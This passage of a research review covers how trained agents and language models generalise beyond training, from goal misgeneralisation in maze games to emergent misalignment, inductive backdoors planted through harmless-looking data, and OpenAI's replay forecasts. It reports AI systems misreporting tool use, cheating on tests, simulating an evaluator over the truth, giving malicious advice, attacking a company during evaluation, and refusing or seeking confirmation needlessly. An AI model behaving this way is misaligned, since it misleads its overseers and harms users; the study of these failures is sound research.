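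| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Believed probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Goal is a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with Z at 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

The second row comes from random sampling, which can miss the most extreme cases. The third row deserves the most attention, because a system may have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. We calculate its bounds by multiplying the observed frequency of good outcomes with Z at 1 by 0.9, then subtracting 1. The result can never be positive, so an assumption of this form never rules out a decision, however closely the proxy matches the good outcomes. To rule one out, we would also have to assume something about how the proxy scores bad outcomes.

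Knowledge of cause and effect, by contrast, tightens the bounds. For example, they are tighter if we know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome once we account for some other measured variable. All these results are theoretical, and Bellot and colleagues illustrate them with the medical example rather than with trained networks.

### What successful adaptation reveals

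Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start with an agent that does well after any of a large set of shifts and ask what it must have learned. The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

Suppose an agent's regret stays small after every intervention that sets or alters a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Then, for almost all decision problems, we can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model's error shrinks to zero as the regret does. The exceptions are finely balanced problems, such as those where a variable affects how widely the score varies but not its average.

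The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a seedling will flower and gets one point for a correct bet. We tell it that the seedling will grow normally with probability q, and that otherwise someone will cut it down. If the agent believes that a seedling left to grow normally will flower with probability p, the chance of a flower is qp, so it should bet on a flower only while qp is above one half. If we lower q from 1 and the agent switches its bet at q = 0.625, its p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

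Repeating this with and without fertiliser shows how much the agent believes fertiliser helps. If we allow a regret of up to 0.05, we can infer from the switch at 0.625 only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84.

Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A training set may not contain this knowledge. Even unlimited labelled examples from one distribution may not show whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features, and an agent needs to know this to adapt to every shift in either.

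The theorem assumes that the agent performs well after every shift, so it doesn't show that training produces an agent like this, and we can't use it to predict that a particular agent will adapt. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment their score depends on, such as labelling a photograph, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further.

Their result constrains the agent's beliefs much more than its goal. They assume we know the function the agent is maximising, and we needed that assumption to infer 0.8 from the bets. An agent that valued a correct bet on a flower three times as much as a correct bet against one would also switch at 0.625 if its p were only 0.4. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good actions for any goal defined over the same variables, so an agent that knows exactly how fertiliser affects seedlings can use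 that knowledge to grow them or to kill them.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. If a cleaning robot goes to the kitchen every evening, it may be rewarded for cleaning the floor or for reaching the charger there.

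Moving the charger to the hall would resolve the ambiguity, and more varied observations often help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments is enough if the agent chooses better actions more often but randomises in a known way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard models of behaviour, a reward inferred from only one environment may recommend the wrong actions once the consequences of actions change.

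These results assume that we know how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose a customer always orders the soup. They may like soup and choose well, or hate soup and reliably choose the dish they like least, or have no preference and order whatever is first on the menu.

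Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify an agent's goals. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and one that treats the agent as acting from habit, without preferences, needs little more than that. A realistic account of human tastes and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about rationality that no amount of observation can supply.

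Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect our predictions of behaviour. The soup lover and the perverse soup hater will order the same dish as each other in every restaurant, so we don't need to decide between them. The customer who orders whatever comes first will order differently from them once the restaurant rearranges its menu, so we need to identify that customer to predict the order.

### The weather reporter

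In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues apply this to training. They imagine an AI system that reads reports from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers also want honest answers about sunshine, but they have no measurements of it, so they can't base the rewards for those answers on whether the sun shone.

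Suppose the developers checked the agent's answers in training against a second weather station. As long as the two stations agreed, an agent that aims to describe the real weather earned the same reward as one that aims to repeat the first station's report. If the first station's wind gauge then jams and shows no wind, an agent that aims to describe the real weather, and knows about the fault, will estimate the wind from the other readings, while one that aims to repeat the report will answer that there is no wind.

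Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* for a goal on a set of distributions if it acts optimally for that goal on each of them. They define *goal misgeneralisation* as being robustly capable for the training objective on the training distributions, but for a different goal on some new distributions, where the agent's actions are very poor by the training objective. An agent that only became worse at reading weather reports would not qualify. Researchers have trained agents whose behaviour seems to fit the definition.

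Their Lemma 1 concerns a training objective U and a rival goal V that have the same optimal actions on every training distribution. On some other distribution, all the actions that are best for V are very poor for U. If the training strategy may return any agent that is robustly capable for U in training, it may return one that misgeneralises.

The proof uses an agent that pursues V perfectly everywhere. Its actions in training are also optimal for U, so the strategy may return it. On the other distribution, it scores very badly on U.

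The impossibility theorem applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent earns reward for matching the labels. The engineer makes no mistakes in training, but would miss subtle flaws in some harder code. An agent that says whether the code is correct earns the same reward in training as one that says what the engineer would say. According to the theorem, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may return one that simulates the engineer. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, because every agent that is optimal in training will reproduce them.

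A strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem doesn't establish this for strategies that favour one capable agent over another. The insect model is a small counterexample to the general claim, because gradient descent from the starting point (0.6, 0, 0) always reaches rule A, even though the only feedback is on outputs. However, somebody has to know that this starting point leads to rule A rather than one of the others.

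Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion in other ways. They could include training situations in which the goals require different actions, and give correct feedback there, but they would have to do this for every harmful rival goal. They could find an evaluator who is never wrong, even on the hardest questions. They could also select agents by examining their internal mechanisms. Training until the agent reaches some level of capability isn't enough, because that eliminates only incapable agents.

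The theorem's conclusion, that developers may get the evaluation simulator if they can't exclude it, is close to its premise. Its contribution is to show that perfect feedback and perfect competence in training don't exclude the simulator. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce such an agent, and a strong enough bias towards honesty could make that very unlikely.

### Do trained networks choose the best action?

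The positive results hold only if the agent acts optimally or nearly so. To allow for a system that overlooks small differences, Bellot and colleagues rule out a decision only when another is better by some margin. In the version of the medical example where 70% of patients have Z at 1, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05. If the system might overlook advantages of up to 0.1, we can no longer predict its choice.

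Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to allow for than small random ones. If a chess beginner often loses their queen and we assume they play well, we have to conclude that they want to lose it. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour treat people as optimal apart from some noise, although people's choices depart from this in known ways, for instance in how they weigh risks and delays. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. We know much less about the biases of neural networks than about those of humans, which psychologists have studied for decades.

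The assumption that the agent is rational also has to hold in the new situation, but our evidence for it comes from familiar ones. Networks can lose their competence when the inputs change, as the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated photographs. An agent that always chooses the best action and one that does so only in familiar situations would behave the same way in training, so we can't use behaviour within the training distribution to establish that an agent is rational outside it.

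Testing an agent in many different environments can make the assumption more plausible, and the assumption should be closer to the truth for more capable agents. But Lemma 1 holds even for a perfectly optimal agent with a perfectly accurate model of the world, so we can't tell from greater competence alone which goal the agent will pursue.

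## How trained systems have behaved outside their training

Competent agents with the wrong goal are possible in theory, and researchers have since produced them with ordinary reinforcement learning, at first in simple video games. Large language models have also surprised researchers in related ways. Some of the surprises were welcome, because good behaviour can also spread to situations not covered in training.

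### Losing a skill and misusing it

In a new setting, an agent may lose its skill, or it may keep the skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in the same agent.

This agent moved around a simulated landscape full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

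When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have scored by standing still or wandering at random. The developers had never rewarded it for following anyone. It also received its past rewards as an input, so it had information indicating that something was wrong.

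*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues explained that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad states that an incompetent one would hardly ever reach. Incompetence can still cause serious accidents, as when a self-driving car no longer recognises lorries and kills someone. But a system that stops doing anything sensible is usually easy to spot, whereas one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can seem to be working until somebody checks what it is pursuing.

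### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. In the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. Training with other random seeds gave the same result.

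"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training, just as "insect" and "leaves" did in the photographs. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. The original training levels had already varied greatly in layout, but that did not help while the coin stayed in the same position.

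Counting coins alone would have hidden much of the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The study also describes an agent that continued to learn on the new levels, without any reward information, and went back for a coin where the ordinary agent stayed stuck.

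Langosco and colleagues' other games show how hard it can be to guess which substitute goal an agent will learn. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the reward didn't specify that either.

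In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

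The CoinRun agent didn't have a single substitute goal. Its training method used two learned parts, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates the reward to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and typically peaked just before the end wall. The presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped there or come back. So "it wants to go right" summarises what the agent has done in the levels tried so far, and other levels might show that this description is wrong too.

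An agent's own success can create the situation that exposes a substitute goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

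Researchers found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which was trained without reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model asked for two unknown values and then worked out a sum. When the next sum was 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, the model asked for the value of 6.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens but reveal little about how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show it. The agent with the misleading partner is better evidence of how common the problem is, because they came across that failure in a system built for another purpose.

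### How few revealing cases are enough?

If 2% of levels were enough in CoinRun, a smaller share might be too few. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a mouse gets up to 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, it may produce the mouse that ignores the cheese whenever α is no greater than ε. For example, training could stop at this mouse if α is 1% and ε is 2%.

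Their alternative trains the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, another program that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets mostly levels with the cheese elsewhere, where it does badly. The method is called *minimax regret* because it aims to minimise the greatest regret that any mix of levels could produce. If the agent can see the whole level, some agent has zero regret on every level, so training to within ε of that ideal leaves the agent with a regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets in use.

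That is a guarantee for new distributions, but it holds only if the adversary can choose the levels that will matter in use and the reward is correct on them. For a language model, nobody knows how to list all the situations that would distinguish good goals from bad ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally worked with smaller shares. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of them worked at 1%.

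One version worked in every game and at every share above zero, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score on each level. A graph algorithm can do this for a small maze, but not for most real tasks. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. The agent rarely scored high on the revealing levels by chance in that game, so the adversary could not estimate how far the agent fell short of the best score. The methods also worked poorly if no revealing levels existed at the start, unless the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

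### Forecasting goals from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training to predict which substitute goal it would learn. Their agents searched 8-by-8 mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some learned one goal, and others learned one goal and then a second. They trained 108 agents this way, and 190 more with an extra object in the maze that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

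The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, even though training put no constraint on which object an agent should prefer. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object, separately for each agent, to three quarters of the pairs and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

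Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, whereas colour mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' maze with the gem and the line. The studies used different objects and networks, so the results don't conflict, but they rule out a simple rule such as "agents follow colour". Agents also still favoured the features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature, so reversing the order of training could greatly change the result.

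To forecast this behaviour, Brown and Young replaced each network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulated how training would change them. These numbers determine a value v for each object. If a maze contains only that object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and changes the values of other objects according to how closely they resemble the goal. The researchers have to estimate the resemblance between features from the behaviour of trained agents. The method has 57 such settings in total, which are the same for every agent.

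If an agent trained only on red crosses has to choose between a blue cross and a red plus, the fitted settings imply that it will reach the cross first in about 57% of episodes, the plus first in about 12%, and neither in the rest.

The table shows how well several methods predicted the behavior of agents whose training histories were not used in the fitting. The loss measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

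| Method of prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Treat every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.207 |
| Use all the stages but ignore their order | 0.155 |
| Use all the stages in order | 0.153 |

No method that gives each object a single score per agent could achieve a loss below 0.092, so the full method closes more than three quarters of the gap between guessing and that limit. Knowing the order of the stages added very little on average, though it mattered greatly for some agents. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two, it was less accurate but still beat guessing, with a loss of 0.185 against 0.378.

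When the method was fitted to all the agents, it identified the more likely object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% on a measure that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither. Both figures are less impressive than they look because the method had already used the same agents' behaviour.

These are forecasts of behaviour outside training, which none of the earlier experiments attempted. But the mazes contain only a few colours and shapes, and the researchers knew all of them. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, who repeated the same training with BERT, they trained each agent with only one random seed, so the results can't show how much the goal would change between runs.

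### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models also go through several stages of training, but their inputs can't be described by a short list of features, and their mistakes can affect people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report.

The best-known example of unexpected generalisation in language models is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o by training it further on a small data set of 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model also produced malicious advice, deceptive responses and claims that AI should enslave humans.

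On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was much lower in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and as high as 50% in the worst case among the models tested. Because most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were acceptable, a short conversation might not have revealed the problem.

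In a further experiment, the user in the training data said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, and fine-tuning on the same code didn't make the model misbehave elsewhere. So the broad effect depended on what the user had asked for as well as on the code. A helpful teacher might write flawed code for a class, but someone who slips it into another person's program is probably careless or malicious.

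One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many *personas*, or characters, from its training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a harmful persona more prominent. A team at OpenAI supported this in 2025 by finding patterns of internal activity that corresponded to toxic personas and showing that strengthening them reliably increased bad behaviour across many tasks. It may also be easier for training to make a model malicious in general than to make it malicious when writing code and helpful otherwise, though both fit the fine-tuning data.

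In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The training answers contained only bird names, but they were names that a person from that century would have used.

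Another data set consisted of 90 harmless facts, such as a liking for Wagner's music, that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on data that matched the benevolent robot from the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot instead. The training data contained no example of those goals, so a developer who searched it for bad behaviour would have found none.

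These researchers chose their data to show that such effects are possible, but the "goblin" habit arose by accident in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After GPT-5.4, investigators found that the mentions came largely in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

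The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the data sets the investigators checked, it tended to score answers to the same problem higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the words became more common under those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent.

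Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason the habit spread. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which could account for part of the spread. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with that personality.

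### Can good behaviour spread too?

If bad advice in one field can make a model worse in others, good conduct might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used a language model to write realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and came with criteria for judging the answers.

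A model then received ordinary reinforcement learning for 95% of its training and these conversations for the other 5%. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it ordinary reinforcement learning. On 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, cheating on tasks and health advice, the first model did better on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

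A narrower experiment came closer to the reverse of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to conversations about health and tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It improved on 17 and did significantly worse on one. Some of the evaluations used programming problems that can't be solved honestly, to test whether a model cheats. On one of these, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large improvement but still far from reliable honesty.

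The researchers also tested whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement, whatever the reward. When they kept the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, while the original reward improved seven. They also tested whether the model did better merely because it had learned to refuse more often. It refused in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, against 1.5%. However, when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

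They then tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
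| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The figures in the middle column show another case of emergent misalignment: training on bad medical advice harmed behaviour well beyond medicine. The beneficial training limited this spread more than it protected the medical answers. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given much of the same protection.

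The gains were smaller on the 16 of 53 evaluations that drew on real ChatGPT traffic. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, though the model still improved on 14 of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluations may be less new than they look. A test for cheating on code and a conversation about a doubtful medical study seem different, but both reward honesty. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants honesty to spread, but it doesn't show what happens where honest and dishonest rules earn the same score.

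*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes another attempt by OpenAI that was less successful. *Midtraining* is a stage between a language model's initial training on text and its later reinforcement learning. Researchers used this stage to train one copy of a model on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and a third copy skipped the stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

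On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one that had read about good behaviour first. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly further from the documents. In conversational tests, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the one that had read about bad behaviour usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks and has opportunities to cheat or break rules in secret, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

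The effects of early training lasted through the next stage in Brown and Young's mazes, but here they had mostly faded by the time the tests moved away from the original documents. Of the two OpenAI studies, only the beneficial-trait training had broad effects. This could be because it rewarded the model's own conduct, while the documents described other AI systems, or because it took place during reinforcement learning instead of before it. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The midtraining study also used only one collection of documents, and its researchers suggest that using more documents or starting earlier might work better.

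### Prediction and hindsight

People had predicted some of these failures before anyone trained the agents. The maze with the cheese in one corner came from a proposal by Evan Hubinger, and the game of keys and chests from one by Matthew Barnett. But they predicted only that a kind of failure could occur, not what a particular agent would do. Shah and colleagues say that the concept of goal misgeneralisation doesn't tell us in advance whether training will produce the intended goal. The theory of minimax regret correctly suggested which training methods would be more robust, but it took experiments to show that ordinary training needed ten times as many revealing levels in one maze game as in another.

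Researchers have mostly discovered how language models behave outside their training before they could explain it. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it. Jagadeesh and colleagues were also surprised at first that good behaviour in health conversations spread to other subjects, and this observation partly inspired their study. They then tested the idea on dozens of evaluations that it could have failed, and it did well on most.

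The persona explanation fits emergent misalignment, the old bird names and the health result. But training on stories about well-behaved AI systems made no average difference to a model's conduct in the agentic tests, where the persona explanation might have led someone to expect an improvement. On some tests, the copy trained on text about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on text about good behaviour, and the researchers say they have no good explanation. An explanation that accounts for each result once it is known, but can't be used to predict which training will have broad effects, gives developers little protection against unexpected behaviour.

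Prediction also requires someone to think of the right thing to measure. After users complained that its model was too familiar with them, OpenAI prepared to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked staff to add those words to the list, which led to OpenAI's first count of them.

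## Tests that resemble deployment, and estimates of rare behaviour

A developer who can't predict what a new model will do wrong can still test it on real user requests and examine the replies. Statistical methods can then use those results to estimate how often failures too rare to appear in a test will occur. Both methods rely on evidence about outputs, so each needs an assumption about how the cases tested relate to the cases that matter.

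### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will behave badly after release. The researchers take recent conversations with the model already in use, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or producing hateful content. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations with the new model to measure how accurate the forecast was.

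The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. They included only conversations whose users had allowed their use, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision. For judging the revised forecasts, it matters most that the team made them before seeing the outcomes.

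Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
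| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The forecasts did best where behaviour changed a lot. OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content is a set of difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

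For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the researchers' main hypothesis. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer on 8. However, nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change, and most may not.

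The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, which removed any difference in what people asked. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. If the simulation had matched ChatGPT's environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will want.

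The replies can also reveal misbehaviour that isn't on the list. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later established that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have found it before release. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period.

### When next month differs from last month

Replay relies on next month's use resembling last month's. This held well enough between successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. But the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it typically changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this weekly variation.

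Tests built from public data resemble deployment less closely, and their forecasts are less accurate. WildChat is a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, published with the users' consent. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through three newer models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor with no access to OpenAI's records could therefore make rough forecasts. Using conversations about two years old reduced accuracy surprisingly little, at least for chat.

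When a model gains a new ability, such as doing a week's work unsupervised, people will ask it for things that no earlier conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results in such cases. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, but a new model may lead a conversation somewhere the old one never went, like the car that drifts towards the edge of the road. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but those experiments used chats, and the result may not hold for agents, which may take hundreds of steps.

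Agents pose a further problem because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each action. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

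They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time, about chance, with all of it. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions in the simulation, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. The second check matters more because a continuation can look real to another model and still contain the wrong amount of misbehaviour.

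### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its experiments can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rarer failures from prompts that haven't yet caused one.

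A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that a reply to it will show a particular behaviour. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. A model might refuse two prompts when each is tried once, even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion.

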